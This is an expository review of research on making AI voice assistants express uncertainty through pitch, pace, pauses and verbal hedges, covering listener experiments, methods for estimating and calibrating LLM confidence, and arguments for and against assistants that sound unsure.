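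Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research by Vullioud and others showing that false statements do more social damage to people who made them confidently. This gives listeners some protection against speakers who never show doubt, but only after listeners discover an error. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to resist an always-wrong assistant only when they found out the correct answers.

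People who discover an error may still learn the wrong lesson from it. Suppose a user arrives at the pharmacy at ten and finds that it opened at nine. The assistant gave this answer in the same voice as its correct ones, so the sensible conclusion is that its tone doesn't indicate whether an answer is correct. The user may instead decide that the assistant is bad at opening times, or stop trusting it altogether. Guyer and colleagues add that people who try to correct for a speaker's influence can overcorrect, and may then find an unconfident speaker more persuasive than a confident one.

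People are more cautious when they know a voice belongs to a machine. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, 53 participants heard emotional speech in short scenarios, with each speaker labelled as human or AI. When identical clips were labelled human, participants trusted the speaker more and were more likely to follow the advice or donate money. Human voices' effects on persuasion might therefore be weaker when the voice belongs to an AI assistant. But a general distrust of AI lowers belief in right answers as well as wrong ones, so it doesn't help people tell them apart.

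### Confident wording in text

Two studies of written or displayed confidence test more directly whether people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants made decisions with the help of an AI that gave a confidence level for its predictions. Only 26% of participants who saw levels that were too high noticed. The rate of misuse, or relying on the AI when they should not have, was 41.3% in this group, compared with 28.2% among participants who saw accurate levels.

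This difference is about one standard deviation, several times as large as the effects of a persuasive voice on attitudes. But participants who saw inflated confidence levels did not report significantly more trust in the AI than the others.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied the wording of an AI's explanation instead. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short scenario and an AI's judgement of whether the behaviour in the scenario was acceptable. The AI's explanation was sound, left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail. Its wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral ("likely", "suggests") or confident ("definitely", "obvious").

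When the wording was hedged, 50.4% of participants said the explanation contained an error, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Trust and agreement with the AI's judgement hardly changed (agreement averaged 3.70, 3.85 and 3.78 out of 7). Confident wording seems to have made people less critical of the reasoning without making them more likely to accept the conclusion.

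The paper calls these percentages error detection rates, but they appear to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones. Participants reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations and in 39% to 69% of the flawed ones, depending on the type of flaw, with an average of about 58%. The percentages for all three kinds of wording are well below 58%, as they would be if sound explanations were counted. Part of the drop with confident wording could therefore be due to fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

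It is uncertain whether either result would carry over to speech. Park and colleagues note that they changed only words, and that real conversation also conveys tone in other ways, including prosody. People can question an explicit signal, such as the word "definitely" or a displayed confidence level, but they may absorb a tone of voice without considering it. A confident voice could therefore be harder to resist than confident wording. But a voice is also a vaguer signal than a percentage and may change people's decisions less.

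The results for text seem to conflict with those for intonation. Confident wording made readers less likely to report flaws, but a confident voice apparently made listeners more sensitive to weak arguments. The two studies differed in medium, topic, speaker and measure, so we cannot tell which difference was responsible.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have played people right and wrong answers in a synthetic voice, varied how sure the voice sounds, and recorded which answers they accept. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

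| Study | Voice | Varied how sure the speaker seemed | Compared right and wrong content | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaiser and Utz | Synthetic | No | Yes | Credibility of the answer |
| Chen and Jiang | Human and cloned | Yes | No | Ratings of the speaker |
| Peng and colleagues | Morphed | Yes | No | Credibility of the speaker |
| Van Zant and Berger | Human | Yes | No | Attitudes and a choice of task |
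| Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues | Digitally altered human | Yes | Strong and weak arguments | Attitudes |
| Park and colleagues | None (text) | Yes | Sound and flawed reasoning | Reported errors, agreement and trust |

The New Jersey Institute of Technology reports an experiment in which participants heard misinformation about COVID-19 from voice assistants, some of which had a personality similar to their own. Afterwards, 41 of the 108 unvaccinated participants said they would get vaccinated, and 25 of these had heard an assistant with a similar personality. But the voices differed in personality, not specifically in how certain they sounded, and a decision to get vaccinated doesn't show that someone believed a false answer.

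A confident voice could make people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so comparing the two matters. In the earlier example, 153 of 200 answers are right and 47 are wrong. If a confident voice raised acceptance from 76% to 81% for right and wrong answers alike, the same increase as in the task-choice experiment, the user would accept about eight more right answers and two more wrong ones. That could be worthwhile if errors do little harm.

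The result would be different if users already accepted most right answers and the voice mainly overcame their doubts about wrong ones. If acceptance rose from 95% to 96% for right answers and from 60% to 70% for wrong ones, the user would accept between one and two more right answers and about five more wrong ones. The existing experiments can't show which of these cases is closer to what happens with a voice assistant.

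## Turning a model's uncertainty into pitch, pace and pauses

To build a confidence-tracking voice, a developer would have to estimate the model's confidence in each answer, find a way of speaking that listeners hear as that degree of confidence, and make the speech software produce it. Researchers have worked on all three steps, but mostly separately.

### Estimating the model's confidence

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other letters can serve as the model's confidence. Confidence is harder to measure for open-ended answers, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes, and the model gives 40% to "five", 35% to "5 p.m." and 25% to "six". The word "five" has a probability of only 40%, although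 the model gives 75% to a closing time of 5 p.m.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answer recurs. If eight of ten samples give five o'clock, the confidence is 0.8. This takes about ten times as much computation as answering once. A method that takes less computation is to have the model state its confidence as a percentage or with a hedge such as "probably". Researchers convert the hedge to a number using people's ratings of such words. In a variant called P(True), the developer asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the confidence.

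Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which is 0 when calibration is perfect. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If an assistant states 95% confidence in each of 200 answers and 153 are right (76.5%), its ECE is 0.185.

In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared these methods in seven languages, using 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, then hedges, then stated percentages. In a smaller test with free-form answers, hedges were better calibrated than token probabilities, but both were poor (ECE of 0.49 and 0.54). Calibration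 was significantly better in English than in every other language except French.

*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that in African languages, the expected calibration error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities, while the two were about equal in English. A voice that relied on stated percentages could therefore mislead some users much more than others.

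Larger commercial models don't follow a single ranking either. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. The table shows some of their results, with the AUC first (0.5 is chance) and the ECE second. "Prompted" means the researchers told the model to hedge when uncertain.

| Model | Hedges, unprompted | Hedges, prompted | Stated percentage | Agreement in meaning among samples |
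|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.72 / 0.43 | not tested |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 / 0.48 | 0.81 / 0.34 | 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 / 0.54 | 0.82 / 0.20 | 0.49 / 0.49 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.22 |

Claude Sonnet 4's prompted hedges separated right answers from wrong ones well, but its stated percentages did not separate them at all. GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern. The AUC figures treat a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so they partly reflect how well each model chose when to decline.

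These models are old, and newer ones can do much better, at least on easier questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUC of 0.96 and 0.94, respectively, and an ECE below 0.05. Agreement among three further samples had an AUC of only 0.77 and 0.79. But the models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are uncertain, and three samples allow only four levels of agreement.

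Agreement between samples failed partly because models repeat their mistakes. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. Stated confidence also depended on how the model was asked for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request, confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of answers, though the answers stayed the same. A voice that switched between "sure" and "unsure" settings at that threshold would change its tone on those answers because of the developer's phrasing.

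Small models are much worse at stating their confidence, which matters for assistants that run on a phone. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that on a hard multiple-choice test, stated confidence had a higher ECE than token probabilities for every main model tested, by 0.29 to 0.58. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers, and that its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.55. A measure of how widely the model spread its probability over the first token had an AUC of 0.70. The paper also gives an AUC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples, but it measured agreement by counting how many samples matched the answer key, which an assistant doesn't have.

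In a conversation, a voice that followed P(True) might start to sound doubtful because the user had objected, even if the objection was wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that P(True) was still good at ranking right answers above wrong ones at the second turn of a dialogue. It barely changed when someone repeated the question or agreed with the answer, and fell mainly when someone contradicted the answer with a rival one.

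### Training a model to report its confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately by rewarding it most when that confidence matches its chance of being right. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the model's stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the average reward is 2*qp* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. For an answer with a 55% chance of being right, stating 55% earns 0.30 on average and stating 98% earns 0.12.

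This training cut the model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a similar scoring rule for the words a model uses to state its percentage. The improvement can be proportionally smaller on unfamiliar questions. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a training method reduced the ECE of confidence pooled from several answers from 0.176 to 0.097 on the kinds of questions used in training, and from 0.305 to 0.182 on other kinds.

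Training can also leave a model with very few levels of confidence. Cacioli raised Gemma's AUC from 0.55 to 0.77 by training it on the results of repeated sampling, after the planned version of the experiment had failed. But the trained model nearly always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%, and it was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy on trivia also fell by 7.5 percentage points. A voice system using these estimates would have two tones to choose from, and neither should sound as doubtful or as confident as the stated percentage.

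### Being faithful and being right

A model's wording can match its own uncertainty without matching its accuracy. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) studied how well wording matches the model's uncertainty, which they call faithful calibration. They split each response into separate claims and compared how decisive each claim sounded, as rated by another LLM, with the model's confidence in it, measured by how many of 20 further responses were consistent with the claim. A response's score is 1 minus the average gap between these two numbers, and the overall score gives equal weight to every level of confidence.

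Without special instructions, the 16 models scored close to 0.5 or below on average. A speaker who always sounds completely certain scores 0.5, as would a flat, sure-sounding voice, because the gap between expressed certainty and actual confidence is then 1 minus the confidence, which averages one half. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the best average to 0.62. The MetaFaith method, which uses an LLM to write prompts that tell the model to reflect on its confidence, improved scores by up to 61%. Human judges preferred responses produced with MetaFaith to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time.

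A voice can score well without helping listeners tell one answer from another. For answers with a single claim, a speaker who always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75, which is higher than any model's average with simple instructions. A developer should therefore also check discrimination.

Faithful expression doesn't protect listeners from errors that the model makes consistently. If all 20 samples contain the same wrong closing time, a faithful voice sounds certain of it. Two methods for improving the match between confidence and accuracy reduced four models' faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. A listener deciding whether to trust an answer needs the estimate that best predicts errors, even if it comes from outside the model.

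Speech software that adjusts the voice according to a model's written hedges, for example by slowing down after "I think", may not be able to convey fine distinctions in confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) calculated the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models on 11 datasets. These averages clustered in a narrow range, and the meaning of the hedges shifted between tasks. Most models seemed to rank hedges consistently, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When they left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For such a model, the presence of a hedge is a more useful signal for the speech software than the choice of hedge.

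### Fitting the voice to what listeners hear

The second step turns a confidence figure into a way of speaking. A speaking rate of 88% doesn't correspond to any particular probability, so the developer has to find out how listeners interpret it. Guessing is risky. In the Freiburg study, "uh" alone lowered certainty about two thirds as much as "uh" combined with a pause and a rising pitch. A designer who used one cue for slight doubt and three for strong doubt would therefore make slight doubt sound much too strong.

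Wollermann and Lasarcyk found that listeners can hear different degrees of uncertainty, but making less confident answers sound less sure doesn't ensure that an answer with 70% confidence sounds 70% sure.

Research on hedges suggests a way to match a voice to a model's confidence. Tao and colleagues had LLMs write answers with various degrees of doubt, and asked five people to rate the confidence of each of 10,000 answers from 0 to 100. They trained a small program to predict the ratings. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 when they asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings directly. These figures probably overstate the program's accuracy, because the researchers discarded ratings far from the average and tested it on only the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings. They mention intonation, pitch and hesitation as signals of confidence that current methods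 don't capture.

For a given voice, the developer would synthesize the same sentences with different combinations of rate, final pitch and fillers. Listeners would judge, from 0 to 100, how likely the speaker thinks the answer is to be right. The developer would fit a curve or a small model to the average ratings, then use it to choose the setting whose predicted rating is closest to each level of model confidence. New listeners should then rate new sentences, since the first ratings may depend on the wording.

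The fit would hold only for the voice and language tested. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers gave lower ratings to strongly worded answers than speakers of most other languages, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher ratings to the most doubtful ones. Ratings of tone of voice could vary by language in the same way. People also gave a range for each written answer, typically 22 to 29 points wide. If they judge tone of voice no more precisely than wording, a voice could convey perhaps three or four distinct levels of confidence.

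### An example with three answers

Suppose a user planning a trip asks an assistant three questions, and the model's confidence in its answers is 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40. The settings and ratings in this table are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

| Answer | Model confidence | Speaking rate | Pitch on the last word | Filler | Average listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum is on Church Street." | 0.95 | 100% of normal | Falls 4 semitones | None | 92 |
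| "It closes at five." | 0.70 | 88% | Falls 1 semitone | None | 70 |
| "The last bus leaves at six." | 0.40 | 84% | Rises 2 semitones | "Um" before "six" | 41 |

The first answer gets the plainest delivery. Listeners rated that delivery 92 for how sure it sounded, and no other setting scored higher. The model's confidence in the answer is slightly above 92, so the voice can't fully convey it.

The developer finds the second setting by interpolation. Suppose listeners rated a voice with a slight fall in pitch and no filler 76 at a speaking rate of 92% and 64 at 84%. The target of 70 is halfway between these ratings, so the developer chooses the midpoint of the two rates, 88%.

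The third answer needs a much larger change, so it gets a filler such as "um", which Kirkland and colleagues recommend for large shifts in apparent certainty. Without the ratings, a designer might have added one to the second answer too. If listeners rated that version 45, an answer that is probably right would sound probably wrong.

### Controlling the voice

The third step depends on what the speech software lets a developer change. *Naturalness from the Script* lists options in commercial systems, including tags, style instructions, voice settings and controls like those of SSML (Speech Synthesis Markup Language), and notes that they are not equivalent. SSML is a long-standing standard whose tags can set the rate and pitch of a word or sentence, or insert a pause of a given length. It suits the table above best because a developer can enter 88% directly, but support varies between systems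 and the same number can sound different in each.

Many newer systems take looser instructions. Inworld's developer guide, *Prompting for TTS*, recommends telling the LLM to put asterisks around words the voice should stress and to use an ellipsis for "trailing off, hesitation, or leaving a thought unfinished". This lets the LLM write hesitation into its reply. But the guide also recommends stressing prices, deadlines and any other word the listener needs to catch. In "It closes at five," that word is "five", which may also be the word most likely to be wrong, and stressing it could make it sound more certain.

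*Monadic Chat* (2026), the documentation for a chat program, describes an LLM that writes delivery cues together with its reply. The program passes both to the speech system. Some of the four supported speech providers, including xAI's Grok and ElevenLabs v3, accept markers inside the text. The documentation's example cues are for laughing, whispering and sounding warm. A developer could add cues for doubt, but these would depend on how the LLM chose to express itself unless the developer also supplied a confidence estimate.

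Liu and colleagues tested a prompting strategy that allowed models to use filler words to signal uncertainty. It raised the faithfulness scores of all five models by 0.02 to 0.08, about as much as several other strategies did. The fillers were written, so the result doesn't show how they would sound in speech.

Written style instructions, such as "sound fairly sure", are easy to use but hard to match to listeners' ratings. A developer can test a list of phrases on listeners, as with numeric settings, but the same phrase may affect the speech differently from one sentence to the next. The developer would therefore have to measure how much the ratings vary as well as their average.

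With a model that generates speech directly, developers may have no chance to attach settings to a finished answer before it is spoken. LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, argues in *Prompting voice agents to sound more realistic* that a chain of separate models can now respond just as fast, which would remove one reason to use a direct speech model instead. The alternative is to train the speech model itself. In principle, developers could use the reward from Guo and colleagues and replace the stated percentage with the confidence that listeners would hear in the audio. They would need a program to predict listeners' judgements. *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (2011) describes an early program of this kind, which used prosody to classify human speech as certain, uncertain or neutral.

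### When only one word is doubtful

Many answers mix facts in which the model has high confidence with others in which it has low confidence. In "The museum on Church Street closes at five," its confidence may be high for the street but low for the time. If the whole sentence sounds doubtful, the user may waste time checking the address. To prevent this, the voice would have to slow down or hesitate only around "five".

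Matching a voice to a model's uncertainty requires a separate confidence estimate for each claim. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for 100 biographical claims with a confidence figure for each, the average was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those it contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, one of them with a confidence of at least 0.90. With a gap that small, most of the false claims would sound nearly as sure as the true ones.

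It is also unclear whether listeners would connect a hesitation to the right word. Human speakers seem to show doubt around the specific words they are unsure of. The program in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* could make an informed guess about which phrase a speaker doubted. But Kirkland's listeners rated whole sentences, which sounded most hesitant with an "uh" in the middle. A listener who hears "The museum on Church Street closes at, um, five" might doubt the street as well as the closing time.

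### Speaking before the answer is complete

To respond quickly, an assistant may start speaking before the model has finished writing. The user may then hear half the answer in a confident tone before a confidence score for the whole answer is ready. Repeated sampling makes this worse if the assistant has to compare the samples before it can speak, and so does having the model state a percentage after the answer.

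Signals from inside the model could be available sooner. Cacioli trained simple classifiers to predict errors from Gemma's internal activity at two moments, just before the answer and at its last token. All of them predicted errors better than the model's stated confidence did, and the best, at the last token, reached an AUC of 0.84. A speech system could use the readings from before the answer to set the tone of the first word. This method requires the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

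A model can also flag doubt while it generates a response. Guo and colleagues trained one to write an uncertainty marker whenever its reasoning reached a risky step, because a score at the end can't show which step caused the problem. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, leaving 41% without a warning. The markers appeared throughout the response. Because they flag reasoning steps, a developer would have to work out which spoken words depend on each step.

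A simpler remedy is to put the doubtful word at the end of the sentence. If the assistant says "The museum closes at five" instead of "Five is when the museum closes", it has about a second more to estimate its confidence before it says "five". It can then still slow down, add a filler or let the pitch rise at the end.

### When the estimate is wrong

An expressive voice based on a bad uncertainty estimate gives users false information about which answers are wrong, whereas a flat voice gives them none. In the earlier example of 200 answers, 153 are right and 47 are wrong. Suppose the user has time to check 100 of them, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. With a flat voice, the user has to choose which answers to check at random, so they will catch about half of the errors and miss 23 or 24.

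Now suppose the voice sounds hesitant for 100 of the answers, and the user checks those. With the good estimate from the earlier example, 45 of the errors are in the hesitant group and the user misses only two. A bad estimate might instead assign 95% confidence to a group in which only 70 of 100 answers are right, and 50% to a group in which 83 are right. The user then checks the second group and catches 17 errors, but accepts 30 that were spoken in the voice's surest tone, which does more harm than a flat voice would have done.

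This estimate has an AUC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. That is unusual but plausible, since Tao and colleagues found an AUC of 0.47 for the unprompted hedges of one model, gpt-oss-120b, on SimpleQA.

Poor calibration alone is easier to fix. If an estimate gives 99% to answers that are right 98% of the time and 85% to answers that are right 55% of the time, it still ranks the two groups correctly. A developer who tests it on questions with known answers can replace 85% with 55% before choosing the tone of voice. This correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same estimate.

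### Systems built so far

As of December 2026, no published system seems to use an LLM's confidence in its answer to control the prosody of its voice. *Investigating the Utility of Surprisal from Large Language Models for Speech Synthesis* describes a similar method, in which a speech synthesizer uses an LLM's estimate of how predictable each word is. But predictability doesn't establish whether a word is true. For example, an LLM may assign a low probability to the unusual time in "The museum closes at 4:40" even if it has just read that time on the museum's website.

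The closest experiment used a game instead of a language model. In *How Can We Live with Overconfident or Unconfident Systems?* (Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2012), 20 Japanese students looked for coins with help from a navigation system that suggested one of three places each time. The system spoke in a recorded human voice with a robotic effect. In one version, it signaled high confidence by speaking quickly with a falling pitch, and low confidence by speaking slowly with a rising pitch. Other versions used words ("definitely" or "I guess so") or a beep after the suggestion.

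For half the students, every confident suggestion was right and every unconfident one was wrong. For the rest, both kinds were right half the time. The system was right equally often in both groups, but its confidence signals showed which suggestions were right only in the first. Students rated their impression of it on a scale from 18 to 126. The expressive voice scored 75.1 in the first group and 49.4 in the second, while the beeps scored 58.2 and 60.0. Students therefore rated the expressive voice above the beeps only when its confidence was accurate. The experimenters set the confidence levels themselves and included no flat voice, so the study can't show whether an expressive voice is better than an ordinary one.

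In a later version of the game, described in *Investigating Ways of Interpretations of Artificial Subtle Expressions Among Different Languages*, Komatsu, Prada and colleagues (2015) measured what 117 players did with the suggestions. They added unexplained beeps to a synthetic voice that spoke English. Speakers of Portuguese, Japanese, German and Mandarin rejected an average of 3.3 to 3.7 of the 12 suggestions with a level beep, and 5.8 to 6.5 of the 12 with a falling one. The falling beep signalled doubt although the voice didn't change. In speech, a falling pitch usually makes a speaker sound more certain, so a developer can't assume that a cue will mean the same thing in a beep as in a voice.

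## Arguments for and against assistants that sound unsure

The case for letting an assistant sound unsure combines four claims: that the assistant has usable information about how likely each answer is to be wrong, that listeners understand doubt in a voice without training, that hearing it improves their decisions, and that it takes them less time or attention than doubt put into words. All four are open to objections, and the claim about decisions has the weakest support.

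### What listeners would gain

An assistant's tone of voice can mislead listeners about how reliable an answer is, because some models' confidence is badly calibrated and a model can be confident in an error it makes consistently. If an assistant hesitates over some answers, people might also treat its fluent answers as guaranteed. Developers can test for both problems before release, in the languages and on the subjects that users ask about. Some assistants would pass and others would not, so the claim that hesitation gives listeners useful information can't be settled for assistants in general.

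People can hear doubt in a voice without training, but what they conclude from it is less clear. Spapens, Vromans and colleagues (2025), in *Raising Eyebrows and Raising Pitch*, filmed a Dutch speaker saying how likely a plan was to succeed, using 28 phrases such as "likely" and "almost never". He said each phrase with rising and with falling intonation. The 100 participants rated him 1.52 points less certain on a 7-point scale when his pitch rose. Their estimates of the plan's chance of success were also less extreme after a rise, and varied more from person to person.

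Doubt in the voice can therefore lower the probability that people have in mind, but tends to raise it if the speaker says "almost never". Listeners seem to conclude that they should rely less on the words, without learning how much less. That may be enough for a user who only has to decide whether to phone the pharmacy before setting out.

Two experiments provide evidence against the claim that vocal doubt improves decisions. Stokes and colleagues' first road-salting experiment, with 109 participants, compared a plain spoken forecast with one that added hedges such as "might", short delays, more slowly spoken numbers and a slightly lower pitch. The doubtful version did not reliably change people's decisions, their confidence or their trust in the forecast. But both versions stated the range of possible temperatures, so the voice could add little information. The researchers also left out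 the cue that listeners in their pilot studies had found most noticeable, a change in the melody of the sentence. They lowered the pitch instead, which in other experiments has made speakers sound more confident.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, gave 36 Chinese participants inaccurate health information in several synthetic Mandarin voices. In an earlier test, 24 listeners had picked out the uncertain voice 77% of the time. Yet participants' average trust in the information was 4.52 out of 7 with a neutral voice, 4.67 with the uncertain one and 4.57 with an exaggerated version of it. People can apparently recognise doubt and still trust what they hear. One possible reason is that the uncertain voice was slower than the neutral one but hardly more hesitant, with pauses taking up 38% of the time compared with 36%. It also sounded uncertain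 throughout, so listeners couldn't compare a doubtful answer with a confident one.

An assistant can sometimes save time by sounding unsure instead of saying so, depending on the cue. A rise in pitch takes no extra time and an "uh" can last less than half a second, while "I'm not sure, but" takes about a second. But the four-second pauses in the robot experiments took longer than any reasonable spoken hedge.

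The claim about attention is harder to judge. Jiang, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes recordings in which brain activity differed between confident and unconfident voices after about 200 milliseconds. When a phrase such as "perhaps" came first, the difference appeared after 100 milliseconds and the brain's response was much smaller. Jiang concludes that words make the voice easier to interpret. If so, a hedge may spare listeners some effort, and an assistant that relied on tone alone would require more of their attention.

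### A steady voice with the doubt in words

The main alternative to a voice that sounds unsure is an ordinary voice that states the doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but I think it opens at ten." People can still understand the words in a noisy kitchen or over a bad connection, the words appear in the transcript, and any speech system can say them. Developers still have to find out how people interpret the hedge, but not how they interpret a particular voice.

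The best evidence for this proposal comes from written answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw answers, with links to sources, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the study called "AI System A". The researchers chose the questions so that four of Copilot's answers were right and four were wrong.

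One group saw the AI's answers unchanged. For two other groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). A fourth group had no AI. All participants could use any other source. The percentages and ratings in the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
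|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | | |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, none of which was reliable when compared with using no hedges. Neither kind of hedge changed how competent and well-meaning people thought the system was, but first-person hedges made them less willing to use it.

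The improvement is surprising because Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have worked by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, when the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 52.0% of the time if its answer was hedged and 43.6% if it wasn't. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. Random hedges therefore raised accuracy by 8.4 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3.0 points on right ones, which is a net gain for a system that is wrong half the time.

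With a more accurate assistant, hedging at random would do more harm than good. In the earlier example, 153 of 200 answers are right. If hedges had the same effects there, hedging a random half of the answers would lose the user about 2.3 correct decisions and gain about 2.0. Hedging only the 100 pharmacy answers, of which 45 are wrong, would lose about 1.7 and gain about 3.8. These estimates rest on small differences that the researchers didn't test separately, but they show why hedges have to track model confidence once an assistant is usually right.

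In the experiment, hedging some answers also apparently didn't make people trust the remaining answers too much. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 32.8% of the time, almost the same as the 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. People in the first-person group did better, at 43.6%. This might change if the hedges were accurate and people learned to rely on them.

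Even with first-person hedges, people who used the AI did no better than people without it, and they did worse on the questions it got wrong. In a later study by Park and colleagues, hedges led people to report more errors but hardly changed how much they agreed with the AI. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which concerns how finely an LLM should break down its uncertainty, notes that attempts to match people's trust to a system's accuracy do not always succeed, and that the format of the information matters.

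Spoken hedges could also become tiresome. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), a paper on conversational navigation, proposes a policy that matches the strength of a system's verbal hedges to its confidence. It also cautions that repeated warnings risk fatigue and that constant hedging may erode trust in reliable answers. A driver who hears "I'm not certain, but" before every turn will probably stop listening to it. Slight changes of tone might be less irritating, though nobody seems to have compared the two over weeks of use.

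### When the words and the tone disagree

A steady voice can undermine a spoken hedge. If a speech system reads "I'm not sure, but it opens at ten" in its usual tone, with a firm fall in pitch on "ten", it sounds certain even though the words express doubt.

Jiang and Pell studied both kinds of conflict with human voices. When a speaker said "I'm confident" and continued in an unconfident voice, listeners' brain activity suggested they were trying to resolve a contradiction. When a speaker said "Maybe" and continued confidently, the brain response came later and involved a region Jiang associates with working out other people's hidden intentions. Brain activity can't show what the listeners concluded, but they may well have thought the speaker knew the answer and was being modest or evasive.

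People have good reason to look for such motives. Ulmer and colleagues point out that speakers often hedge out of politeness, especially towards someone of higher status. In research they cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although both conditions were equally common. They may have assumed the speaker was softening bad news. A user who hears a brisk "I'm not sure, but" could similarly take it as good manners or as a disclaimer the company requires.

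Spapens and colleagues' results suggest that when tone and words conflict, tone would at least partly shape listeners' judgments, since people judged the same phrases differently when only the intonation changed. Eight participants in the Mandarin study also complained that the voice sometimes contradicted or overshadowed the text in the question-answering task. A designer who expresses doubt in words should therefore at least avoid an emphatic delivery. Slowing the doubtful word slightly and reducing the final fall in pitch would make the voice match the hedge without adding an "um".

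For a thesis at Delft University of Technology, *How Emotional Expressiveness Affects Trust Formation in a Conversational Decision Support System*, Zhang (2023) asked 151 people to find suitable housing with an assistant's help. Some versions of the assistant used emotional words such as "incredible", and some spoke with a wider range of pitch. Neither had a reliable effect on trust. The study varied how emotional the assistant sounded, not how certain, so it provides little evidence about how expressing doubt through words and prosody affects trust.

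### Whether a machine's "um" is honest

Some critics object to making assistants sound unsure, even if it helps, because a speech program that says "um" sounds as if it is searching for an answer when it already has one. *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation* (Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Dula and others on "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which designers use a machine's human likeness to influence people.

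Those who want assistants to sound unsure reply that a neutral tone already misleads listeners. In Jiang and Pell's research, 60 listeners rated how confident voices sounded. Confident voices averaged 4.5 and unconfident ones 2.3. Neutral voices averaged 4.0, higher than the 3.5 for voices meant to sound nearly confident. An assistant that gives a 55% guess in a neutral voice therefore conveys far more certainty than the guess warrants.

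A similar argument applies to the text LLMs learn from. *Preserving Pragmatic Integrity*, a conference abstract, proposes that removing hesitations from transcripts before training may turn tentative remarks into flat statements and make models overconfident. It outlines a test using more than 700 interviews from a Brazilian television programme but reports no results.

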